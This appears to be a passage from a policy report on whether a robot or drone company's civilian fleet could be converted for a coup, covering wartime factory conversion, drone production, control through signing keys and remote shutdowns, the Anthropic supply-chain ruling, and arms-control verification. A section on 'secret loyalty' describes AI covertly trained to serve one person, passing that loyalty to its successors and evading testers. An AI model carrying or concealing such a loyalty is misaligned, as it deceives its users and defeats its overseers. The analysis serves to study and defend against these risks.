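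In July 2026 Zelenskyy said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The defence ministry's buying agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to an October report (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

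Most of these drones came from new companies rather than converted factories. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counted 41 new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and attributed almost all of the recent growth to drones. The typical product is a small attack drone. According to Just Security, these drones cost $300 to $400 each, and production rose from no more than 5,000 in 2022 to about three million in 2025.

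Ukraine's drone production is more worrying than the wartime car plants because small workshops could assemble the drones from parts that hobbyists and camera-drone makers already used, and larger companies could copy whatever worked. Ukraine did not need Ford's steel dies or a building half a mile long. Even with a national effort, it took about two years to go from thousands of drones a year to more than a million.

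Russia's best-known drone factory is in Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that the authorities had set up to attract ordinary manufacturers. In late 2022 Russia arranged to use the zone to build the Iranian Shahed, a long-range attack drone with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres. Iran provided the design, training and kits of parts. Workers first assembled the kits, then made the bodies themselves and gradually replaced more of the Iranian parts.

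Drones from Alabuga first appeared in the war around the summer of 2023. The factory made about 2,700 that year, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and by the middle of 2025 it was making several thousand a month, including cheap decoys. It employed local students, some of them teenagers, and young women it had recruited in Africa. Some of the women said they had expected jobs in catering or hospitality. A Ukrainian drone hit the site in April 2024, but production kept growing.

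Alabuga made its first drones in less than a year because it started with parts made by someone else. A power seeker could not easily do the same without a foreign government's help, and would then have to answer to that government.

### Renault and Volkswagen

The French procurement agency first approached Renault about drones in July 2024, according to Blick. In January 2026 Renault confirmed that it would build a long-range attack drone with the defence company Turgis Gaillard. The contract is worth up to €1 billion over ten years and the goal is 600 drones a month, according to French reports cited in *French carmaker Renault to produce long-range drones for French forces* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

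The Chorus drone has a wingspan of ten metres and can carry a 500-kilogram warhead, according to Pujol (2026) in *Renault va produire 600 drones kamikaze Chorus par mois au Mans*. Renault's engineers simplified the wings and body so that robots could weld them. They also replaced a jet engine that cost at least €700,000 with a €15,000 piston engine, accepting a lower speed.

In June 2026 the French armed forces minister said that Renault, one of Europe's largest manufacturers, would start mass-producing drones before the end of the year. In October, more than two years after the first approach, Renault had not yet started. When it showed journalists round its van plant that month, it was still waiting for orders and for its drone lines to open, and it expected to have a first demonstrator by the end of the year.

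Renault may still have been able to go faster. France was not at war, and Guillaume and Loeve report that the country had no firm plans to buy Toutatis in large numbers. A company in that position has little reason to spend money on moulds early.

Other French projects are similar. *France's drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor* (Loeve and Guillaume, 2026) counts at least six partnerships between car and defence companies in the first seven months of 2026. In one of them, the drone maker Delair and the German parts supplier Schaeffler agreed in June to set up a line that would make about 100 drones a day by November. If Renault, Schaeffler and another supplier, Forvia, carry out all their plans, they will make up to 60,000 drones a year, as many as Ukraine makes in a little over two days.

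Volkswagen's project is at an earlier stage. The company decided in 2024 to stop making vehicles at its factory in Osnabrück, Germany, in summer 2027. On 7 September 2026 it reached a preliminary deal to sell the site to Aurelius Capital, an Israeli investment company, and the state of Lower Saxony. Labour officials expect the deal to save about 1,400 of the 1,800 jobs, according to Amann and Steitz in *Volkswagen finds defence future for German plant amid major overhaul*.

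The new owners plan to work with Rafael, one of the companies behind Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, and may make parts for such systems. Globes' *German Iron Dome parts production to begin in 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for production. But Volkswagen says the sale still needs final agreements, approval from the companies' governing bodies and regulatory reviews.

Volkswagen is therefore leaving the factory rather than making arms there itself. A Qatari fund that holds 17 per cent of Volkswagen's shares objected to the talks with Rafael, according to The Jerusalem Post's *VW CEO confirms Iron Dome production talks*. The objection did not stop the deal, but a power seeker with outside shareholders could expect them to object even to plans well short of a missile factory.

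### First units and mass output

The table measures time from the date in the first column. That date marks a contract or agreement in some cases and a ground-breaking or the start of a war in others, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Case and starting date | What already existed | First unit | Larger output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler tanks, August 1940 | Drawings from an army arsenal | 8 months | About 900 a month after 28 months |
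| Ford bombers at Willow Run, April 1941 | A bomber in production elsewhere, and early work on tools | 17 months | One every 63 minutes after 35 months |
| GM naval aircraft, January 1942 | Five car plants and finished designs | 7 months | Large numbers in the second year |
| Spitfires at Castle Bromwich, July 1938 | A finished design and a peacetime plan | 23 months | 56 a month after 26 months; 320 at the peak |
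| GM ventilators, March 2020 | An approved design in small-scale production | 1 month | 30,000 in total after 5 months |
| Small drones in Ukraine, February 2022 | A few makers, many volunteers and civilian parts | Already in production | More than a million a year in the third year |
| Shahed drones at Alabuga, late 2022 | An Iranian design, training and kits | Less than a year | Several thousand a month after about 30 months |
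| Renault's Chorus drone, July 2024 | A defence company's design | Demonstrator due after 29 months | 600 a month planned |
| Volkswagen's Osnabrück site, September 2026 | A skilled workforce and Rafael's technology | Possibly 2027 | No public target |

Ventilators, a fairly simple product with a settled design, had the shortest time in the table. Complicated weapons took about two or three years to reach mass output, even when governments urgently needed them. If a robot company needed that long, a government would have plenty of warning, provided it could recognise what was happening.

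### When the civilian product is already a drone

A drone manufacturer would skip much of the work of setting up mass production. It has already replaced screws with clips, cut its moulds and trained its workers, and its suppliers deliver motors, batteries and cameras by the thousand. If the military version can use the same body, the company will already be mass-producing drones when it decides to convert.

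Suppose a company makes 5,000 delivery drones a month and its owner wants 20,000 armed ones. Building the bodies would take four months. If designing and testing the changes took three months, the company could make ordinary drones in the meantime and convert them later, so it would have 15,000 bodies ready when the tests ended. Unsold stock is common in manufacturing, and four months of it might not look strange.

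If the owner can get only 2,000 explosive charges a month, arming 20,000 drones will take ten months, even if the factory can build them faster. As drone bodies become easier to make, how soon the drones are ready for military use depends more on the supply of parts that the civilian version lacks.

A delivery drone might also be a poor weapon. It is designed to be quiet, safe over people's heads and good for thousands of flights, so it costs far more than a Ukrainian attack drone that flies once. The delivery drone's owner might do better to design a cheap new attack drone, as the chief executive does in the scenario by Davidson and colleagues. A new design would again require some work on tools and suppliers, although a very simple drone needs little of it, as Ukraine's workshops show.

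A humanoid factory can quickly make more of its existing model, but the humanoids tested in Ukraine had weak joints, short battery life and trouble with damp. Correcting those faults requires a new design, new parts and months of tests, so the factory could not quickly make robots good enough for military use.

General-purpose robots could make factories easier to convert. Each of Ford's dies could press only one shape, whereas a robot that can use any tool might assemble delivery vans in the morning and drones in the afternoon. AI could also do the work of Ford's 1,000 tool designers much faster, and a robot workforce would not need housing. If this happened, conversion would take less time than it did in the past, perhaps much less.

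But some steps would remain slow. Steel moulds take time to cut, chemical plants take years to build, and a design has to fail in the real world before engineers can correct it. Today's robots are also much less flexible than this. The humanoid that DeepMind tested at Mercedes needed weeks of extra training to sort one kind of bracket.

### Explosives, ammunition and communications

A robot company has no ordinary reason to make or buy explosives, and even governments have struggled to get enough. The United States stopped making TNT, one of the main military explosives, in 1986 and came to depend on imports. In November 2024 the US Army awarded a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky. Despite urgent demand and plenty of money, it did not expect the plant to open until 2028.

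Artillery shell production has been similarly hard to expand. In March 2023 the European Union promised to send Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it delivered only about half by the deadline. American output of the most common large shell rose from about 14,000 a month before the invasion to roughly 40,000 a month in 2025. The US Army had hoped to reach 100,000 a month by October of that year.

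Part of the trouble was propellant, the material that drives a shell out of the gun. Its main ingredient is nitrocellulose, which civilian companies also make for lacquers and inks. In 2025 the German arms maker Rheinmetall bought one of them, Hagedorn-NC, to turn its production to military use. So chemical plants can be dual-use too, but they are a separate industry with few producers and close supervision, and a robot company would have to buy its way into it.

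The Ukrainian drone industry ran into the same problem. For much of the war, the army received many small drones without explosive charges, and units had to find or improvise their own. These units had an army's stores and soldiers who knew how to handle explosives. A private company would have neither, and accidents during the work could easily reveal what it was doing.

Rifle ammunition is a partial exception, at least in the United States, where civilians buy billions of rounds a year. But rifles are less useful to a robot company than drones with explosives, because robots that can handle a rifle well are still being tested. If a power seeker needed thousands of people to carry the rifles, the resulting force would be an ordinary militia.

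Communications would be the other large gap. Civilian drones use radio links that work well when nobody interferes with them, but military links have to resist jamming, block false commands from an enemy, and keep working when some equipment is lost. Even Renault, one of Europe's largest carmakers, with plenty of electronics engineers, leaves this part of Toutatis to Thales.

Drones that trail an optical cable avoid jamming, but they use up many kilometres of fibre. Russia's only optical fibre factory, in Saransk, stopped work after Ukrainian drones struck it in the spring of 2025, and Russia had to rely on fibre from China. A power seeker could not count on such imports after his government had closed the border to him.

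This gap may shrink. Drones that find their own targets need less contact with an operator, and a company that already ran its own satellite network would start with much better communications than Renault did. But an owner who cannot contact a force also cannot order it to stop, wait or cross the street, which would be a serious drawback for someone trying to frighten a capital into obedience without destroying it.

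None of these shortages matters for coercion without weapons. A factory could make more unarmed robots to watch streets or block doors without any explosives. The shortages protect a government mainly against attempts at harder tasks, such as fighting an army.

### What wartime governments supplied

All the fast conversions had government support. The US government owned Willow Run, and Ford only operated it. The government ordered the bombers, helped to pay for workers' housing, and in April 1942 banned all non-essential construction, which left more steel and labour for war plants. It had also stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, so Ford and its competitors did not have to choose between making tanks and serving their usual customers.

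According to Komersant, Ukraine's government removed value-added tax and import duty on drone parts and offered to pay up to 80 per cent of the cost of some projects. Martins reports that Ukraine's drone budget was $2 billion in 2024.

Ukraine's arms factories did not have enough orders to keep them busy. European Security & Defence (2026) reports an official projection that the industry would be producing $35 billion worth of goods a year by the end of 2025. But UNITED24 Media puts the government's domestic orders in 2025 at $12 billion and says the armed forces could not afford everything the industry could make. Much of the $35 billion was probably unused capacity.

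A power seeker would not have this difficulty, because he would be his own customer. He might not need much money either. At $400 each, excluding explosives, 100,000 small attack drones would cost $40 million, less than Unitree's profit in the first nine months of 2026. Ford and the Ukrainian workshops needed orders and money, but a rich company could build small drones without a government's help.

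Materials are harder to replace. A wartime government can order a chemical plant to supply the arms industry first, but a private buyer has to persuade the supplier to sell. The supplier needs a licence to sell explosives and would ask why a delivery company wanted them.

The law is an even greater obstacle for a power seeker. In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to order GM to make ventilators, although GM was already preparing to do so. A government could use a similar law against a power seeker, whose suppliers might suddenly have to put its orders ahead of his. It could also cut off his electricity or send police into the factory, and he would have no lawful way to resist. Russia's Alabuga drone factory survived an attack by a drone that had flown more than 1,000 kilometres, but a raid by the Russian police would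 be much harder to survive.

The wartime comparison also overstates the task in one way. Ford was helping to equip an air force for a world war, while a power seeker who wanted to seize a capital for a few days might need thousands of drones rather than millions. At the 100 a day that Schaeffler and Delair planned, one production line would make 10,000 in a little over three months. The factory premise is therefore plausible for small drones, but only if the owner can get explosives for them, and the history of car plants gives no reason to think he could.

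The owner of a robot company might get much further by becoming an arms maker lawfully than by converting his factory privately. European governments are now asking civilian manufacturers to build drone lines, and are introducing them to companies that can supply the warheads and radios. A robot company that accepted would receive orders, licences and partners that it would lack in a private conversion. It would also have the army as a customer, military inspectors in the building and an outside company in charge of the explosives. The owner would have a real weapons factory, and his chances of misusing it would depend on who could give orders to the weapons and to the people who made them.

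## Who would command the converted machines

On the assumptions used earlier, a power seeker who can command half his fleet needs a fleet of about 26,700 humanoids to police a city of one million. If he can command only a tenth of it, he needs 133,000. Most of a robot company's machines belong to its customers, so the number its founder could command depends on how much control the company kept when it sold them.

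### Ownership, operational control and updates

Three different people can have power over the same robot. The legal owner may sell, lend or scrap it, and a court would make a thief return it. Whoever has operational control can make it act or stop. Whoever can update its software can change how it responds to everyone else's orders.

Suppose a supermarket buys a humanoid robot to stack shelves at night. The supermarket legally owns the robot, and the night manager has most of the operational control because she assigns its tasks through an app and can press its stop button or lock it in a storeroom. But the manufacturer has kept the right to send updates. The robot accepts new software only if the software carries a digital signature, a code that can be produced only with a secret key kept at the manufacturer's headquarters. This is a sensible safeguard against strangers installing their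 own software, but it also prevents the supermarket from doing so.

The manufacturer could then do a lot without the supermarket's agreement. If the app worked through the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer could block the night manager's instructions or replace them with others. It could also switch the robot off or install software that ignored the app. If the robot sent back video, the manufacturer could watch the shop. But it could not unlock the storeroom or recharge a robot that somebody had unplugged. The manager could also disconnect the robot from the shop's wifi, which would block the manufacturer's orders and updates unless the robot had its own mobile connection.

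If the supermarket leased the robot, the manufacturer or a finance company would still own it and could lawfully take it back at the end of the lease. Under some contracts, the customer pays for the robot's work and the manufacturer's staff supervise it remotely. The night manager might then be able to do little more than press the stop button. Some companies keep robots for their own use, as Amazon does with its million and Tesla has done so far with most of its Optimus robots, so no outside customer can stop them.

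The owner of a machine may not control its software. The tractor maker John Deere's licence bars owners and independent mechanics from modifying the software on its vehicles, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). Some American farmers have got round this by installing pirated Ukrainian versions. Customers with physical access to a machine and enough time may therefore be able to take over its software, but few would manage it in the first hours of a coup.

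### The leader, the hijacker and the state

A fleet could come under hostile command in three ways. The company's leader could give the order. An outsider could hijack the machines, as in the scenarios of Vermeer and colleagues. Or the state could requisition them, legally taking them for public use whether or not the company agrees.

Each route has different obstacles, so we can infer little about the others from evidence that one is open. Hackers who take over a robot at a conference show that its security has a flaw, but not whether the manufacturer's engineers would carry out an illegal order, because a hijacker does not need the engineers. A chief executive with the signing key does not need a security flaw, but he does need people or AI systems willing to use the key for him. A requisition law gives the state a right to the machines but no means of making them work.

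A defence against one route can make another easier. A company that keeps its only signing key in a vault makes hijacking much harder, but whoever controls the vault can command the whole fleet. A government override could stop a rebellious chief executive, but hijackers could try to steal it, and a president who wanted to stay in office illegally could use it.

### Tractors, trains and satellite terminals

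Suppliers have disabled machines in the field several times. In the simplest case, Russian soldiers stole 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol. The magazine *Farm Equipment* reports that the dealership, not John Deere, locked them, so manufacturers may not be the only companies that can disable machines.

The evidence for the story is thin. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister) relied on one Ukrainian businessman, although the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said the stolen machines were locked. DW adds that some experts thought hackers could unlock them, and that the thieves could still sell the parts.

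In Poland, the train manufacturer Newag was accused of disabling its own trains through their software. In 2022, several of the trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired the security research group Dragon Sector to analyze the trains' control software. In December 2023, the group reported finding code that could disable a train if it stood too long at the map coordinates of competitors' workshops. Pressing a particular sequence of buttons in the driver's cab would unlock the train. Newag denied installing the code, suggested that hackers might have done so, and sued the researchers.

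If the researchers are right, the lock needed no message from outside, and the railway ran the trains without knowing the lock was there. Disconnecting robots from the internet would not protect a customer against such a lock.

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has had the largest effect on a war. Ukraine's army uses it to direct drones and aim artillery. In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced near the city of Kherson, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in the area, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result.

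Ukraine still recaptured both places that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Zadorozhnyy writes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Musk had promised, four months before the report appeared, that Starlink would never turn off its terminals.

Musk said that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it there. The better-known story that he switched it off over Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships is wrong, and Walter Isaacson, the biographer who told it, conceded that his account was flawed.

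On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked the terminals that Russian troops were using. These had been imported through other countries and registered to front men, and by the end of 2025 the troops had fitted some to drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the lines (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines. According to TechSpot, only terminals on a list of verified users can now connect, so SpaceX can refuse a particular terminal without cutting off everyone around it.

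In each of these cases someone stopped a machine or a service, but nobody gave a tractor or drone a new task or target. Stopping a machine can take a single message, while directing 10,000 robots through a hostile city takes working software, steady connections and constant decisions. The cases are therefore good evidence that a robot company could withdraw its machines from a country's shops and hospitals, but much weaker evidence that it could turn them into a military force. The gap between stopping and directing machines may be smaller for robots than for tractors, because a humanoid that takes its daily instructions from the manufacturer's servers could receive harmful ones the same way.

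### Musk's "robot army"

Musk has been unusually open about wanting to keep command of the robots his company builds. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before Tesla's shareholders voted on his pay, he told investors that his "fundamental concern" was whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" if he built an "enormous robot army". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it, but not control. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* reports that he then had about 13 per cent of the shares and thought he would be more comfortable with 25 per cent.

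Musk was mainly complaining about ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors how to vote and had opposed the pay plan. He called them "corporate terrorists" because many index funds follow their advice. Electrek, which is very hostile to Musk, replied that anyone who controls an army should be removable. Musk had robot workers in mind. Michigan Public (2025) reports that he imagines one for every person on Earth, all running Tesla software.

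Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's pay package on 6 November (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Musk*), with more than 75 per cent of the votes in favour (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *Tesla Trillion*). The award comes in 12 parts, each worth 1 per cent of the company's shares. If Musk meets the series of targets required to receive them all, his stake will rise to about 25 per cent. The other shareholders could still outvote him, but he would need far fewer allies to win.

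The vote did not decide who can give orders to an Optimus robot. Shareholders can replace directors, and directors can replace a chief executive, but neither group can make a robot stop. If a board dismissed the chief executive on the night of a coup, he could go on commanding the fleet until somebody inside the company cancelled his passwords and took away the signing key.

### The Anthropic ruling

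In 2026 an American court had to decide whether a supplier's influence over its product could endanger the government that bought it. The AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped the military and its contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon said Anthropic might shut off Claude at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not control its models once they were deployed.

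A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk on 25 September, by two votes to one. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

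The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this referred to people with hostile aims. The majority held that to manipulate something can simply mean to operate or control it. It therefore looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), in which the technology industry association CCIA criticises the ruling.

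Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about deception, and that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August a judge in California had ruled against the government over a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing.

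If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude a robot manufacturer for being able to disable or redirect its machines, without proving that the manufacturer intended to. This is close to monitoring capacity instead of intentions, which would help in dealing with a company like Birch, whose founder has told nobody his plan. But the law covers only what the government and its contractors buy, so it would not affect the supermarket's robot or the robots a company keeps for itself.

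The ruling could also weaken the protection that machines provide against an executive coup when they refuse a head of state's illegal orders. The majority counted Claude's refusals as part of the security risk, so a manufacturer that wanted military contracts might decide to sell robots that refuse fewer orders.

### Secret loyalty

A chief executive who gives an illegal order normally needs somebody to carry it out. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could remove that need. An AI system has a secret loyalty if its developer has built it to serve one person covertly while it appears to serve its users. A secret loyalty differs from a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a system misbehave when it receives a particular signal. A robot with a backdoor might open a gate when somebody says a password, whereas a secretly loyal robot would work out for itself what its master needed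 and could adapt when his plans changed.

In April 2025 it was still very hard to train a secret loyalty into a prominent AI model. AI systems could deceive their users only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and the training would have taken so much technical work that other people at the company would probably have noticed. Davidson and colleagues expect it to become much easier if AI takes over AI development. A chief executive could then tell the systems that train the next model to make it loyal to him, without involving any human engineers. That model would help train its successor to be loyal too, and so on until a loyal model was running the army's robots.

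A founder could simply give orders to robots he kept, so a secret loyalty would be most useful in robots he had sold. Even if customers had to approve every update, they might test software that was already loyal to him, find nothing wrong, and approve it. The software could also be loyal to someone other than the robot's manufacturer. Apptronik's humanoid at Mercedes runs on a Google DeepMind model, and when one company builds the body and another trains the AI, the AI company is in a better position to hide something in the model.

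A secretly loyal robot would still need to be charged and to have a way of knowing when to act. Testers might also catch it by trying the model in a huge range of situations, studying its internal activity or searching its training data for signs of tampering. Davidson and colleagues think detection may remain possible, but doubt that inspectors would succeed if their own AI were much weaker than the company's or if they could not see the training data.

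### Engineers, directors, customers and whistleblowers

A founder who still depends on human staff has a harder task. Suppose a conversion needs the knowing help of 40 employees, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling somebody. The chance that all 40 cooperate and keep quiet is about 13 per cent. If AI reduces the number of accomplices needed to five, the chance rises to 77 per cent. These figures are rough because real employees influence one another, and a single refusal may not stop the plan.

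Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of officials refusing an order. President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals badly damaged Nixon politically, and he left office the following year. A coup may be over in a day, so political damage like this would come too late to stop it.

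The Kherson shutdown is not encouraging. The engineer told his colleagues, "We have to do this," and they complied. Reports of an outage appeared soon afterwards, but people who lost their connection could not tell whether a fault, sabotage or an order had caused it. The public learned of Musk's order only in July 2025, almost three years later. Still, Musk was asking staff to suspend a service, and the people who described the order to Reuters believed he feared a Russian nuclear attack. Far fewer engineers would help send robots against their own parliament.

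A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, but it may need the staff's support. In November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Those employees could have sided with the board instead. If the workforce had consisted of AI systems loyal to the chief executive, the board could not have won them over.

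In the first few hours, customers may be a better check than anyone inside the company, because they have the robots in their buildings and do not work for the founder. A shop's night manager can press a robot's stop button without asking anyone, but the robot might leave the shop before she notices. Customers are also a weaker check if most of the fleet belongs to a few large ones whose managers are slow to act or are friends of the founder.

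Whistleblowers can act before any robot has moved. American law makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving the police truthful information about a federal offence. But employees at a company like Birch would have nothing to report until the founder confided in somebody or began to convert the robots.

### When the state takes the fleet

A government could try to take over the fleet. An American president has limited power to do this in peacetime. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed presidents to requisition equipment, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so.

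Other American laws allow seizures in narrower circumstances. In wartime the president may take control of transport systems, which would probably include driverless lorries and taxis. When war has begun or is imminent, he may take over a factory whose owner refuses to fill military orders. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes for public use.

None of these laws was written for a company that attacks the government. Ordinary criminal law would probably work faster. Police with a warrant can seize machines being used to commit a crime and arrest the people in charge of them, and the president can send troops to suppress a rebellion.

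China's government has wider powers. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can order mobilisation when it sees a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The state may then requisition equipment and buildings from companies and individuals, who must hand them over but can claim compensation. The exemption for household necessities would not cover a company's robots.

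Chinese firms make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and many of those robots are now abroad. A Chinese requisition order would have no legal force in a warehouse in Ohio. But if the manufacturer could still update the robots there, the Chinese government might be able to control them by pressuring the company, without owning or hacking any of them.

Seizing machines does not make them usable, as the Russian soldiers at Melitopol found. To use a fleet, a government would need the signing key, the servers and people who understood the software, and a hostile founder might destroy the key. But to defeat the founder, the government would only have to stop the robots, and it could do this by cutting the power to his depots, shutting down mobile networks and telling customers to lock their machines away. This gives a lawful government a considerable advantage over a private power seeker,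 as long as officials and police still follow its orders.

A head of state who wants to keep power illegally would be in a much stronger position than a company's founder. He could present seizing a fleet as an emergency measure and send the police to make the company's engineers cooperate. The courts might stop an American president, as they stopped Truman, but in an executive coup he would already have weakened or removed them. China's Communist Party leaders already control the army and the legislature, so they do not need to seize power, but robots could make them less dependent on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

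Such a ruler could wait until other people had built the robots for ordinary reasons and then take them. He would not have to found a company, persuade investors or hide a plan for years.

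## Telling preparation from ordinary business in time

Whoever commands a civilian fleet still needs time to convert it to military use, and a government that recognises the conversion early enough can step in. How early a government can recognise it depends on how different the preparations look from ordinary business.

Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientists who wrote about the inspectors in Germany's 7,000 factories, argue that two properties, distinguishability and integration, make arms control treaties between states much harder to police for some dual-use technologies than for others. These properties vary between technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe use them to explain why governments have agreed to limit battleships but not cyber weapons. They argue that dual use alone cannot explain this, because almost every technology is dual-use to some degree.

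### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

1. Physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a germ looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
2. Development process. Some military products need their own designs and equipment. Others share nearly everything with a civilian product, as nuclear weapons share fuel plants with power stations.
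3. Deployment. By the late 1960s the superpowers were putting nuclear missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so an observer could tell which was which.
4. Conversion speed. If conversion is slow, other governments have what Vaynman and Volpe call a "window of observation", in which they may notice a new weapon before it is ready.

The attributes can support different scores, so Vaynman and Volpe weigh them for each technology before scoring it high or low. A low score means inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation.

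Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the country that allows them. Suppose two rival states agreed to ban armed drones. Each would want to inspect the other's civilian drone factories to check that they were not making armed ones. But the inspectors would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb, and they might copy the design of a valuable battery system. Nuclear plants are more isolated, so inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

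The two properties give four combinations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Few obstacles to a treaty. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | A treaty needs close inspections, but governments can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Governments resist close inspections but can manage without them. Example: warships | The "dead zone": a treaty needs close inspections that governments will not tolerate. Example: drones since 2006 |

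The superpowers' attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could reach and repair a satellite could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who considered it civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

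### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 kinds of weapons and vehicles that carry them. Because some changed over time, the test covered 29 episodes. They found strong support for the theory in 23, moderate support in one, and no clear evidence either way in five.

Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the convention that Biopreparat violated, and the treaty had no verification system.

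The result is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory and also scored the cases. A treaty can also be missing for other reasons. They left out technologies such as semiconductors partly because governments have had little reason to limit them, so the lack of a treaty would prove little. The same may be true of motor vehicles, which they count as strong support. They claim only that technology is one of several influences on arms control.

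Drones are the closest comparison to a robot company's products. Vaynman and Volpe date the technology from 1982, when Israel used drones to find targets in Lebanon, and rate military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006. There were hardly any civilian drones in those years, and a military drone such as the American Predator needed forward bases and special data links. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of larger drones.

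From 2006, when the Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence, Vaynman and Volpe score civilian and military drones as hard to distinguish. The two kinds began to look alike, share innovations and do similar jobs, such as patrolling and tracking. Converting either kind into the other also became easier. In 2006 American agencies made a Predator suitable for disaster relief by removing its weapons and most advanced sensors. Governments have since discussed new limits on drones but have not agreed on any.

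The change was surely more gradual than a single date implies, and the largest military drones still look nothing like delivery drones. But the scores stop in 2020, and the war in Ukraine has since strengthened the case for the low score, because soldiers there armed the same small drones that hobbyists fly.

### Humanoids, warehouse robots and driverless lorries

Vaynman and Volpe did not score humanoids, and they excluded ground robots from the drone category because they see such robots as extensions of cars or armoured vehicles. The scores below are this report's own and apply the four attributes to the machines of 2026. A "low" score means the machine is hard to distinguish.

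| Attribute | Humanoids | Warehouse robots | Driverless lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Low, unless the robot carries a weapon | High: most are useless outside a warehouse | Low: army supplies can travel in an ordinary lorry |
| Development process | Low until somebody tests weapons | Low: military and civilian stores need the same robots | Low |
| Deployment | Low for guarding a door, high for fighting | High: they stay in one building | Low: both kinds use public roads |
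| Conversion speed | Low for unarmed tasks, high for combat | High: no update makes them useful in a street | Low: they can block a road within an hour |

Humanoid robots have no single score for how easily military preparation can be detected, because that depends on the task. A humanoid that blocks the door of a ministry can be physically identical to one that greets visitors there, differing only in its orders. A humanoid that fights would need weapons, stronger joints and protection from rain, most of which an inspector could see.

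The nearest precedent for driverless lorries and pickups is the "technical", a civilian pickup truck with a heavy weapon mounted on the back. The weapon is the only visible difference from a farmer's truck, and the crew can cover or remove it. No treaty has ever limited such trucks.

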